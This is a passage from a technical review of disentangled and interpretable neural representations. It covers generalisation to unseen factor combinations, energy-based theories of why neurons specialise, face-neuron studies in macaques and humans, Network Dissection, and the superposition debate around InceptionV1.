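Researchers also hoped that separate units for shape and position would let a network handle a square on the right after seeing squares only on the left and other shapes on both sides. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, using VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and the 3D shapes. They removed certain combinations from training, then checked whether the models could reconstruct them.

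The models succeeded when the gap in the training data was tiny, such as missing ellipses of one size range and one range of angles in one corner, but failed when it was larger. When all squares on the right side were removed, about a sixth of dSprites, none of the models drew them correctly. The degree of disentanglement made no difference to whether a model succeeded, but when they failed, more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones tended to draw a familiar shape.

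Because no trained encoder was perfectly disentangled, Montero and colleagues also gave the true factors directly to a decoder, which failed on the same combinations. They then tried a task that requires recombination. The network receives two images and an instruction such as "take the shape from the second", and has to draw the first image with that change. Training on this task produced well-separated codes, but the error still rose from 50 on training images to 346 on the combinations missing from training.

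Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested the opposite direction, from image to factors. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, including β-VAE, Ada-GVAE, ordinary supervised networks and networks pretrained on large photograph collections. About 30% of each dataset was available for training. The rest contained new combinations, values between those seen in training, or values beyond them. For each factor, accuracy was

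R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

Accuracy generally fell on the new images, most of all on photographs of the robot arm and less on new combinations of the 3D shapes. When a factor went beyond its training range, the models tended to predict a value inside that range. The methods designed for disentanglement did worse overall than ordinary supervised networks, but among those methods, accuracy correlated with DCI disentanglement at 0.63.

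One result from Schott and colleagues favors readable units. When only one factor took an unfamiliar value, models usually still predicted the other factors accurately, although these predictions varied more between models. An unusually large object would thus cause a model to misread its size, but not necessarily the background color.

### Why separation in training is not enough

A unit can follow its factor perfectly on every training image and still go wrong on a new combination. Suppose pose p and light l both run from −1 to 1, and the training set contains no scene in which both are positive. Consider two possible pose units:

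u = p and v = p − max(0, p) · max(0, l).

In every training scene at least one of the maximums is zero, so u and v are identical. Any disentanglement score computed on those scenes is therefore perfect for both units. But in a new scene with p = 0.8 and l = 0.5, u is 0.8 and v is 0.4, and moving the lamp changes v. Both units fit the training data equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases.

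Real encoders seem to behave more like v. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues trained highly disentangled models and found that the encoder moved combinations left out of training toward the codes of familiar ones. When the dSprites training images had no squares on the right side, the models typically drew the wrong shape in the correct position. The error remained when the researchers trained encoders directly on the true factors, so better separation during training would not have fixed it.

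Schott and colleagues' control experiment fits this account. They replaced the encoder with an ideal code that kept the factors separate even on the test images, and a network reading the factors from that code reached an R² of at least 0.99. The difficulty is therefore in producing a correct code for unfamiliar scenes, since the factors are easy to read from one. Generating images from a correct code is a separate difficulty, because the decoder failed even when given the true factors.

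A model's performance on new combinations of factors also depends on which combinations were missing from training. The models in *Lost in Latent Space* performed well when training lacked certain pairings of floor and wall color. These two factors control different pixels, so a network can learn each one from its own part of the image. Shape and position affect the same pixels, so the network also has to learn how they interact. By this criterion, DC-IGN's pose and light are a hard combination, since both affect the shading of the same face. If a driver-monitoring system's training data had no images of a head turned left under light from the right, its pose unit could be wrong in that scene despite excellent scores on the training data.

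### Later work on new combinations

These failures have persisted in later tests. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained several hundred VAEs and found that classifiers using their codes often did no better than chance at identifying new combinations of shape and size. Linear classifiers did even worse, which suggests that the failures were not caused by overly flexible classifiers.

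*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) examined networks that start from fully separated factors. Later layers usually mixed the factors again and memorized training examples, then superimposed those memories for new combinations. Designs and training data that forced the network to render the separated factors worked much better. A readable code layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network keeps the factors separate, and someone who inspects only that layer could miss where they mix.

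In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), the most consistent model separated the computation and training signals for different factors, and it outperformed the others on almost every pair of factors. Some pairs, such as object size and camera height in the robot-arm images, remained hard for most models. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still treats interacting factors as the hard case. Its method stores each object's attributes with their roles, such as "yellow" with "color", and adds operations to retrieve and transform them, so it does not rely on separate units alone.

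## Separate neurons in theory and in the brain

Most of the networks described so far were trained with a loss or procedure meant to separate factors. Brains are not designed this way, yet some of their neurons each respond to one attribute. In a rat's entorhinal cortex, for example, a grid cell fires at regularly spaced places on the floor regardless of where objects are, while an object-vector cell fires when the rat is at a certain distance and direction from an object. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) argue that this specialisation could arise because neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy.

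### The price of mixing

Suppose a face under a lamp varies in pose p and light l, each rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The two are independent, and every value is equally common. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of p and l plus an offset large enough to keep the activity from going negative. The neuron's energy use is defined as its average squared activity. Since p and l average zero, this equals the variance of its activity plus the square of its offset.

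| Code | Activities of the two neurons | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | p + 1; l + 1 | 2.67 |
| Mixed | (p + l)/√2 + √2; (p − l)/√2 + √2 | 4.67 |

Every neuron in the table has a variance of 1/3, so the two codes differ only because of their offsets. The first mixed neuron is lowest when pose and light are both −1, and it needs an offset of 1.41 to keep its activity from going negative there, whereas a separate neuron needs only 1. If activity could be negative, no neuron would need an offset and the total for each code would be 0.67. Nonnegativity therefore favors the separate code over its 45° rotation, which independence alone cannot do.

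Whittington and colleagues prove this for any number of independent factors with variance σ² and extremes −a and a. They fix the total variance of the neurons at C, so that the network cannot save energy by going silent. With the smallest possible offsets, the energy is

(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₘ|,

where Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in neuron j, and the sum runs over all neurons and all ordered pairs of different factors. The first term is constant. The second is zero only if no neuron has two nonzero weights, so the cheapest codes are exactly the modular ones. They need not be compact, because several neurons may share a factor at no extra cost.

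A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors. It needed a correction because the published version did not require the code to be linear in the factors, an error Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted. Whittington and colleagues now include a counterexample in which the activities of four neurons are the positive parts of u, −u, v and −v, where u = (p + l)/√2 and v = (p − l)/√2. Each neuron is silent half the time and needs no offset. With the same total squared readout weights, this code uses half the energy of the best linear one (0.67 against 1.33), although every neuron mixes pose and light.

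By the same arithmetic, splitting p and l themselves into positive and negative parts also uses 0.67 units of energy. So separate neurons no longer have an energy advantage in this example once neurons can fall silent. This is a serious gap, because real neurons fall silent, and so do the ReLU units in many artificial networks, which output zero whenever their input is negative.

The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. Whittington and colleagues found that deep ReLU networks with penalties on activity and weights learned separate neurons for six independent factors. When the inputs were cubed mixtures of the factors, only the later layers separated them. On the rendered 3D shapes, forcing a β-VAE's latent means to be nonnegative raised its MIG scores.

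Sparse factors, which are absent from most scenes, may close part of the gap. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, analyse when a single nonnegative factor I should occupy a pair of oppositely tuned neurons, as some signals in the retina do. One channel is enough if

P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩,

where the angle brackets denote averages. For a factor that is otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, this means being absent more than 3/7 of the time, or about 43%. For several sparse variables at once, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that nonnegative activity and an energy constraint make one variable per neuron optimal. These results suit attributes such as glasses, which most faces lack, better than pose, which every face has.

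### Corners matter more than independence

Real attributes are seldom independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived an exact condition for modularity that applies to any data set. Their network is a linear autoencoder with nonnegative activities. It reconstructs the factors perfectly while minimizing the energy of its activities plus a penalty on its squared weights.

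For two factors, measure p and l from their averages, and choose their signs so that neither has a minimum further from zero than its maximum. The cheapest code is separate if and only if, for all nonzero weights w₁ and w₂,

(min(w₁p + w₂l))² + 2w₁w₂⟨pl⟩ > (w₁ min p)² + (w₂ min l)².

The left side is the loss for one neuron that mixes the factors, and the right side is the loss for two neurons that carry them separately. Both sides omit the variance terms they share. The minimums are taken over the data set and set the offsets. If even one pair of weights violates the inequality, the best code contains some mixing. The inequality omits the weight penalty because separating the factors never increases it.

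Three small sets of scenes show how the condition works. For each set, we can compare the energy used when separate neurons encode p and l with the energy used when the neurons encode their sum and difference, each divided by √2 and given the smallest possible offset.

| Scenes (p, l) | Correlation | Separate | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), equally common | 0 | 4 | 6 |
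| The same scenes, the first two 40% each, the others 10% each | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), equally common | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the third set, the lamp is always central when the head is fully turned, and the head faces forward when the lamp is at either extreme. The sum p + l therefore never falls below −1, so a mixed neuron needs a smaller offset. With both weights equal to 1, the condition fails because it would require 1 > 2. In the second set, a correlation of 0.6 makes no difference, because both factors can still reach their lowest values together.

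The condition can also be stated geometrically. If the scenes are plotted as points, the lowest values and the correlations define an ellipse, and separate neurons are optimal exactly when a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose it. For the first and third sets, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square in the first set contains this circle, but the diamond in the third cuts across it. Dorrell and colleagues showed that removing a single point from a data set can switch the best code from separate to mixed.

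If every combination of extreme values occurs, the condition always holds, however strongly the factors are correlated. This is close to Simon and colleagues' assumption that every combination occurs within a bounded range. It is also easier to satisfy than the requirements of the usual VAE losses. Träuble and colleagues found that those losses produced mixed units when size was correlated with viewing angle. But in the exact theory, a combination of extreme values matters however rarely it occurs, which seems implausible for a brain. Dorrell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement of perfect reconstruction, and found that very rare points don't affect a network that is allowed some error.

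They then tested nonlinear networks. In one task, an image contained a single lit pixel, and a ReLU network had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. Removing corner combinations made the hidden neurons mix the two answers. Making the answers just as dependent on each other while keeping the corners caused less mixing. An autoencoder for several factors and a disentangling network for images showed the same pattern.

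Recurrent networks, which carry their activity from one moment to the next, behaved similarly when they had to produce two waves. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, as with cos t and cos 2t, the faster is at its highest whenever the slower is at its lowest, so the corner where both are lowest is missing. The neurons mixed these waves, but they kept the waves separate when the ratio of the frequencies was irrational.

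### Grid cells near a reward

Two 2019 recording studies of the entorhinal cortex had seemed to disagree. Boccara and colleagues found that the firing patterns of grid cells warped toward rewarded places, so the patterns reflected both position and reward. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid pattern but left it purely spatial.

Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to whether position and reward were independent. Dorrell and colleagues object that position and reward were not independent in either experiment, and attribute the difference to the range of combinations that could occur. Boccara's animals had fixed reward sites for a whole day, which made some combinations impossible. Butler's animals also spent periods foraging for randomly scattered food, so every combination could occur, though some were much more common.

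To test the idea, Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to report an animal's position and its displacement from a reward. They varied the share of rooms in which the reward had one of two fixed locations. The networks used separate neurons for position and reward unless every room had fixed reward locations, in which case the neurons mixed the two.

This matches the published findings, but Dorrell and colleagues did not reanalyse the recordings for this comparison, and the theory came after the results it explains. The two experiments also came from different laboratories and may differ in other ways. A stronger test would repeat Boccara's experiment and add a short session of random rewards. If the theory is right, the grid cells should then stay purely spatial.

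### Single face neurons in macaques

The grid-cell comparison uses factors an experimenter already knows. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) asked whether the factors a β-VAE finds by itself also appear in single neurons. They used earlier recordings of 159 neurons from two macaques viewing 2,100 photographs of faces. The neurons were in area AM, a region of the inferotemporal cortex that responds strongly to faces.

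Higgins and colleagues trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, using ten random seeds for each of 40 values of β. They kept the 51 models with the highest UDR, the label-free score based on how closely models resemble one another. They therefore selected models for their quality, not for how well they matched the neurons.

The matching worked in three steps:

1. For each neuron, fit a regression that predicts its response to a face from the model's latent units. The method was lasso regression, which drives unneeded weights to zero.
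2. Measure how concentrated the weights are. A neuron scores high if one latent unit has nearly all the weight and low if many units share it equally.
3. Average over the neurons to get the model's alignment score.

Unlike most comparisons between networks and brains, this score changes when the model's code is rotated. A model that stores the sum and difference of two attributes may predict a neuron perfectly, but it needs two units, which lowers its score. The score does not fall when several neurons match the same latent unit.

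The β-VAEs aligned with the neurons better than every alternative:

- an ordinary autoencoder and an ordinary VAE;
- PCA and independent component analysis of the photographs;
- a classifier with the same encoder as the β-VAE;
- VGG-Face, a much larger face-recognition network;
- the active appearance model, which describes faces using landmarks that people place by hand.

When Higgins and colleagues replaced the recordings with random weighted sums of the neurons' responses, the alignment scores dropped sharply. This is the most direct evidence that the β-VAEs' units correspond to individual neurons and not just to directions in their joint activity. Random codes with equally few active units scored lower than the β-VAEs, so sparseness does not explain the result. Small subsets of the neurons, when scored against the full set of 159, did no better than the β-VAEs. Across all 400 models,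 alignment rose with UDR (correlation 0.96).

In a further test, they estimated the latent units of a β-VAE from 12 matching neurons, one for each unit, and used its decoder to draw 62 faces it had not seen. The ordinary autoencoder needed 30 neurons and the VAE needed 27. People rated the β-VAE's drawings above the autoencoder's but no better than the VAE's, so its advantage over the VAE was that it needed fewer neurons.

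The labels given to the latent units are less certain than the units' alignment with single neurons. When 300 people chose from 17 descriptions of what each of 11 units changed, an average of 32% picked the most popular description, compared with 12% expected by chance. For the least clear unit, only 11% did. The photographs showed frontal faces in normal light without strong expressions, so the study leaves open whether single neurons separate pose from lighting.

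### Human face areas

*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) studied human brains using an existing set of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data. fMRI records blood-flow signals from small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Four people had each seen about 8,000 faces once and 20 test faces at least 40 times.

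Soulos and Isik trained a FactorVAE with 24 latent units on celebrity photographs. They looked at traversals and agreed on labels for 16 units, such as smile, skin tone and 3D rotation, and judged the other eight entangled. They then fitted a weighted sum of all 24 units to each voxel and used it to predict the voxel's response to the test faces.

The FactorVAE and an ordinary VAE predicted activity in two face-selective regions, the occipital and fusiform face areas, about equally well, and both did better than VGG-Face. Separation therefore made the model easier to interpret without improving its fit to the brain. A linear fit to all the units could hardly have detected a benefit from separation, because it gives the same predictions however the code is rotated.

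The labels did let Soulos and Isik test which attributes predicted responses in each region. A unit for lighting and face width and another for image tone predicted responses in the occipital area. Smile, skin tone and background predicted those in the fusiform area, as did one of the entangled units. Soulos and Isik also decoded which of the test faces a person was viewing. The eight units relevant to identity did almost as well as all 24, but the entangled units also did better than chance. Excluding the entangled units because they have no label would therefore leave out part of what the model shares with the brain.

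### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons respond to combinations of the variables in a task rather than to a single factor. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes it from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated properties.

Mixing factors in one neuron can be useful. Suppose an animal must act whenever the face and the lamp point to the same side. No weighted sum of a pose neuron and a light neuron picks out those scenes, but a neuron that responds to the product of pose and light does. A population with many such neurons lets a simple readout learn many different rules. Researchers have applied this argument especially to the prefrontal cortex. It supports only nonlinear mixing, because a neuron that stores the sum of pose and light gives a linear readout no more information than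 two separate neurons would.

Some apparent mixing may come from the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated. Each neuron in their network followed one object. But an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would see neurons for the third that seemed to respond to both.

When applied to hippocampal recordings, the analysis method *INTENSE* (2026) attributed about 40% of apparent mixed selectivity to correlations among behavioural variables. These correlations did not explain the rest. Dorrell and colleagues likewise accept that some entorhinal neurons combine position with velocity, which helps the animal update its sense of where it is.

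A different reply is that functions can be separate even when neurons are not. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks, then removed parts of a network's activity and scored how selectively this harmed one task while sparing another. The table covers two tasks that share no computation.

| What they removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
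|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Groups of directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Groups of directions after a more general linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus outputs are always positive, while tanh outputs can also be negative. The results fit the theory that nonnegativity aligns functions with neurons, but tanh also levels off at both ends, so the sign is not the only difference. The tanh network keeps its tasks partly apart, but someone who examined it one neuron at a time would not find the separation, so it doesn't make individual neurons interpretable.

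### What a match says about the brain's objective

The macaque result accounts for only part of the neurons' activity. For about 10% of the neurons, or roughly 16 of the 159, a single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the best active appearance model. The β-VAEs also carried less information about faces than most of the alternatives. Higgins and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, and report that a more suitable set of faces yielded at least twice as many disentangled units. The larger set of units could account for more of the neurons' activity, but this remains a prediction until someone compares those units with the neurons.

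Even a complete match would not show that the brain minimizes anything like the β-VAE loss. A β-VAE's units line up with factors largely because of the form of its noise, and a brain could develop similar units for other reasons. Whittington and colleagues cite the same macaque result as support for their account based on nonnegativity and energy. The recordings fit both explanations, so they can't be used to choose between them. Higgins and colleagues call disentangling only a "plausible" objective.

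Their comparisons do rule out some simpler explanations, since alignment was weaker when the same encoder was trained as a classifier or the same autoencoder was trained without the β penalty. The tuning of single neurons may also be less arbitrary than critics fear. Dorrell and colleagues (2026) prove that if nonnegative neurons have sufficiently different responses, equally good codes differ only in the order of their neurons. This applies only if the brain is solving the assumed problem optimally. Real neurons also have other needs. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) notes that baseline firing may protect cells from a buildup of ions, though it uses energy.

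Correlated attributes could help distinguish the two explanations. If two attributes of faces are strongly correlated but every combination of their extremes occurs, the linear form of the energy theory predicts separate neurons, whereas a β-VAE tends to mix the attributes. Recordings from animals that had learned such a set of faces would therefore be better evidence about the brain's objective than another overall alignment score.

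## Neurons in image networks not trained to separate attributes

An image classifier is trained to name what a photograph shows, with no reward for representing attributes in separate neurons. If some of its neurons still each respond to a single attribute, separation can be a by-product of learning a task. Researchers can also test artificial networks in ways they cannot test brains, by recording every neuron's response to every image, then changing the network and training it again.

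### Naming neurons automatically

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with images in which people had outlined and labeled things. They merged several such collections into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. In a convolutional network, "neuron" here means one filter, whose activity forms a map across the image. Scoring a neuron takes four steps:

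1. Find the level of activity that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
2. Enlarge each activity map to the size of its image and mark the region above that level.
3. For every concept, divide the area that lies in both the marked region and the outlined region by the area that lies in either. This is the intersection over union, or IoU, and both areas are totals over the relevant images.
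4. Label the neuron with its best-matching concept, provided the IoU is above 0.04.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its neurons detect.

With this cutoff, marked and outlined regions of equal area need to share only about 8% of their area to pass. A much higher cutoff would exclude good detectors of large things. Suppose a concept fills 10% of the images and the neuron marks 0.5% of them. Even if every marked point lies on the concept, the IoU is only 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

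Human raters also checked the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognize scenes. In its last convolutional layer, people could make sense of 194 of the 256 neurons. For those neurons, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the lowest layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few suitable words for simple patterns.

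The score uses only a neuron's strongest activity and its best-matching label, so it doesn't measure modularity. A neuron can count as a detector for one concept while also responding to another. Bau and colleagues show one neuron that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets.

### Rotating a layer

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that individual neurons in the higher layers were no easier to interpret than random weighted sums of neurons. If that were generally true, naming neurons would be a poor way to study a network, since any weighted sum of neurons could be named just as well.

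Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Write f(x) for the layer's 256 activities at a location in image x, and g for the rest of the network. They drew a random rotation Q and treated the 256 numbers in Qf(x) as new units. As with the 45° turn of pose and light, no information disappears, because a network that first undoes the rotation,

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr),

gives exactly the same outputs as before. Yet the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less.

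Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both had fewer detectors afterward. They also tested whether a network could learn from a rotated layer without being given the inverse rotation, by freezing the lower layers and retraining the upper ones. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

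The two codes contain the same information and support nearly the same accuracy, so neither information nor accuracy can explain why one has so many more detectors. Something in training must favor the neurons' own axes. The most likely cause is that each neuron's activation function acts on that neuron alone. For example, rotating the axes would change which values a ReLU sets to zero. This explanation is an inference, but it agrees with Whittington and colleagues' theory, in which nonnegative activity favors encoding different factors in separate neurons.

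The rotation test shows only that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, because a random rotation of 256 neurons makes every new unit a blend of nearly all of them. It does not rule out that a carefully chosen direction would match a concept better than any neuron does.

Training methods and layer width also affect how many detectors appear. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to color gray images had almost no color detectors, presumably because its input had no color. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activities during training, slightly raised accuracy but sharply reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer, from 256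 to 768 neurons, added many detectors and barely changed accuracy. Widening it further added few more.

### Single channels of an image generator

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network whose generator makes images such as realistic faces. The filters in each layer produce maps called channels, and a separate style number adjusts the strength of each channel. The generator computes all the style numbers from one shared code, W. People often edit StyleGAN images by changing W, or an extended version called W+ that gives each layer its own copy of the code. Either change affects many channels at once.

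*StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) instead changed one style number, or channel, at a time. It gave a simple method for finding channels that control a local region of the picture, such as the hair in a portrait, and reported that these channels are surprisingly well separated from each other. It also compared kinds of control by attribute dependency, which measures how much an edit aimed at one attribute changes the others. Single-channel edits had significantly lower dependency than edits in W or W+.

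This is close to what DC-IGN achieved with its light unit, although nobody had assigned these channels a role. Like DC-IGN's demonstrations, it is evidence that a channel can control an attribute, not that the attribute can be read from the channel. Because the method searches for channels that work well, its successes do not establish what share of all channels control a separate attribute.

### The cat and car neuron

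Much of the debate about single neurons concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that Bau and colleagues call GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described how its neurons combine the outputs of earlier neurons. For example, curve detectors feed a circle detector, and wheel and window detectors feed a car detector. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the early neurons into families, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same feature at different angles. The same families seem to recur in other networks.

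The later layers were much harder to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron that responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector passed its signal to neurons in the next layer that mostly seemed to detect dogs.

Cases like these led to the superposition hypothesis, which proposes that a network with more features than neurons represents each feature with a combination of neurons, and that these combinations overlap. Cats and cars rarely appear in the same place, so one neuron could respond to both with little confusion. If this is right, the features exist and are separate, but nobody can find them by examining one neuron at a time.

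### Three features in two neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage ran the basic experiments on a model that Olah suggested, showed that small networks do learn such codes. The model compresses a list of features x into a smaller number of neurons, h = Wx, and reconstructs the list as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

For example, suppose three features (a cat, a car and a tree) are each either absent (0) or present (1), and there are only two neurons. Each feature has a direction 120° from the other two, and b is zero.

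| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When only a cat is present, the activities are 1 and 0. To reconstruct each feature, the network multiplies these activities by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the products, which gives 1 for cat, −0.5 for car and −0.5 for tree. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the reconstruction is perfect. The network also perfectly reconstructs any other feature that appears alone.

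The network makes reconstruction errors when features appear together. A cat and a car together produce activities of 0.5 and 0.87, from which the network reconstructs each at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and the network reconstructs nothing.

The alternative is to give the cat and the car a neuron each and leave out the tree, always estimating its value as the average. The table compares the total squared error of the two codes when each feature is present independently with the same probability.

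| Probability that each feature is present | Three features share two neurons | Two features have a neuron each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.072 | 0.160 |
| 33⅓% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.563 | 0.250 |

So with these two codes, sharing is better when each feature is present less than a third of the time. Training a network to reduce its error can therefore favor unreadable neurons when features are rare and neurons are scarce. Dorrell and colleagues' energy theory does not cover this case because it requires perfect linear reconstruction, which needs at least as many neurons as factors.

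The neurons in this example have no activation function of their own, so the three directions need no particular alignment with the axes, and the network would work just as well if the whole triangle were rotated. *Toy Models of Superposition* also covers networks whose neurons have activation functions, and finds that they can compute with overlapping features.

The toy model shows that superposition can happen and what would encourage it, but not whether it explains the cat and car neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with neurons, as when one neuron encodes the sum of pose and light and another encodes their difference. Both neurons are then polysemantic, even though there are as many neurons as features and the features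 don't have to overlap. A single polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. A layer that demonstrably carries more features than it has neurons would be better evidence.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the same network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features from a long list. It found curve detectors that were not apparent in any single neuron and that filled gaps in the range of curves the known neurons cover. It also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret. The extra curve detectors may not be separate features, however, because the joint activity of two neurons tuned to neighboring angles already indicates an angle in between.

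### Two networks that draw the same skull

A shortage of neurons may not be the only reason networks tangle their features. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar (not the Kumar of DIP-VAE), Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that how a network reaches its solution also matters. They compared pairs of networks that produce the same image but arrived at it differently.

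One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Each image comes from its own small network, which computes the color of each pixel from that pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the center. Between generations, an algorithm made random changes to the weights, added neurons and connections, and picked each neuron's activation function from a list that included sine waves and bell curves.

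The other network learned the finished picture, such as a skull, by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting all weights in small steps to reduce the error. To make the two networks comparable, the researchers first converted the evolved one into ordinary layers without changing its computation.

These networks are unusually easy to inspect because a neuron's activity across all the pixels forms a picture that shows everything the neuron does. With a classifier, by contrast, researchers can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

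The evolved networks built their images from parts that made sense, and when the researchers varied individual weights, recognizable parts of the picture changed separately. The networks trained by gradient descent produced the same pictures from disorganized pieces, and varying their weights disturbed several things at once. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Entangled" has roughly its usual meaning, and "fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms. Each mechanism works only in some contexts, so the problem is more than a lack of compactness.

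A network can draw a symmetric picture with or without representing the symmetry internally. A neuron that computes a bell curve of x, exp(−x²), has the value 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If the rest of the network receives x only through this neuron, the left and right sides of the picture must match, and a change to one eye of the skull changes the other in the same way. A fractured network could draw the same two eyes with unrelated neurons, but nothing inside it would represent the symmetry, and a small change to the weights could easily destroy it.

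Networks can therefore behave identically but have very different internal structures. The rotation test also showed this, but there the researchers rotated the layer themselves, whereas here training produced the poorly organized code.

The reason for the difference is less clear, because the networks differ in much more than the use of gradient descent. The evolved ones started small and grew gradually, gained suitable activation functions as they evolved, and had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the cause is pursuing a single fixed objective, and they say other uses of gradient descent might avoid the problem. The choice of pictures may also matter. People on Picbreeder probably kept breeding from networks whose small changes produced interesting variations, which would favor separate controls. Since each picture came from an evolved network, Kumar and colleagues already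 knew that a tidy network for it existed.

They describe the setting as a toy domain. Each network draws a single picture, while a classifier must handle millions, and this variety might force it to reuse mechanisms. They only hypothesize that large models have the same fault. The experiment mainly gives a reason not to assume that networks become better organized as they perform better.

### Were the classic examples misread?

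In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation that *Zoom In* had helped to establish, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata proposes instead that faults in the network's architecture made its late layers "overflow", and that weak tools made them look even less coherent. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

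The main evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. Researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that the field had since adopted to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together, the smallest networks should have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

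Cammarata also reinterprets the old examples. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes and to V-shaped jets of water from fireboats, while round things lower its activity. The older method generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, which tends to add whiskers and fur because the training data contain so many animals. The revised method keeps the generated image closer to how real photographs activate the network, and it examines what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it.

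On Cammarata's reading, the supposed dog neurons in the car circuit detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which include both dogs and cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If this is right, it removes an important piece of evidence for superposition in image networks.

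Cammarata also tested scarcity directly by reducing an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. 高 reports that all ten were interpretable but broader than before, and that one neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata's theory predicts this outcome, but superposition does not predict arbitrary mixing under all conditions. In the example with the cat, the car and the tree, sharing is worse than dropping a feature once each is present more than a third of the time. The experiment therefore counts against superposition only to the extent that the layer's features are rare at any one location.

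### Related things in one neuron

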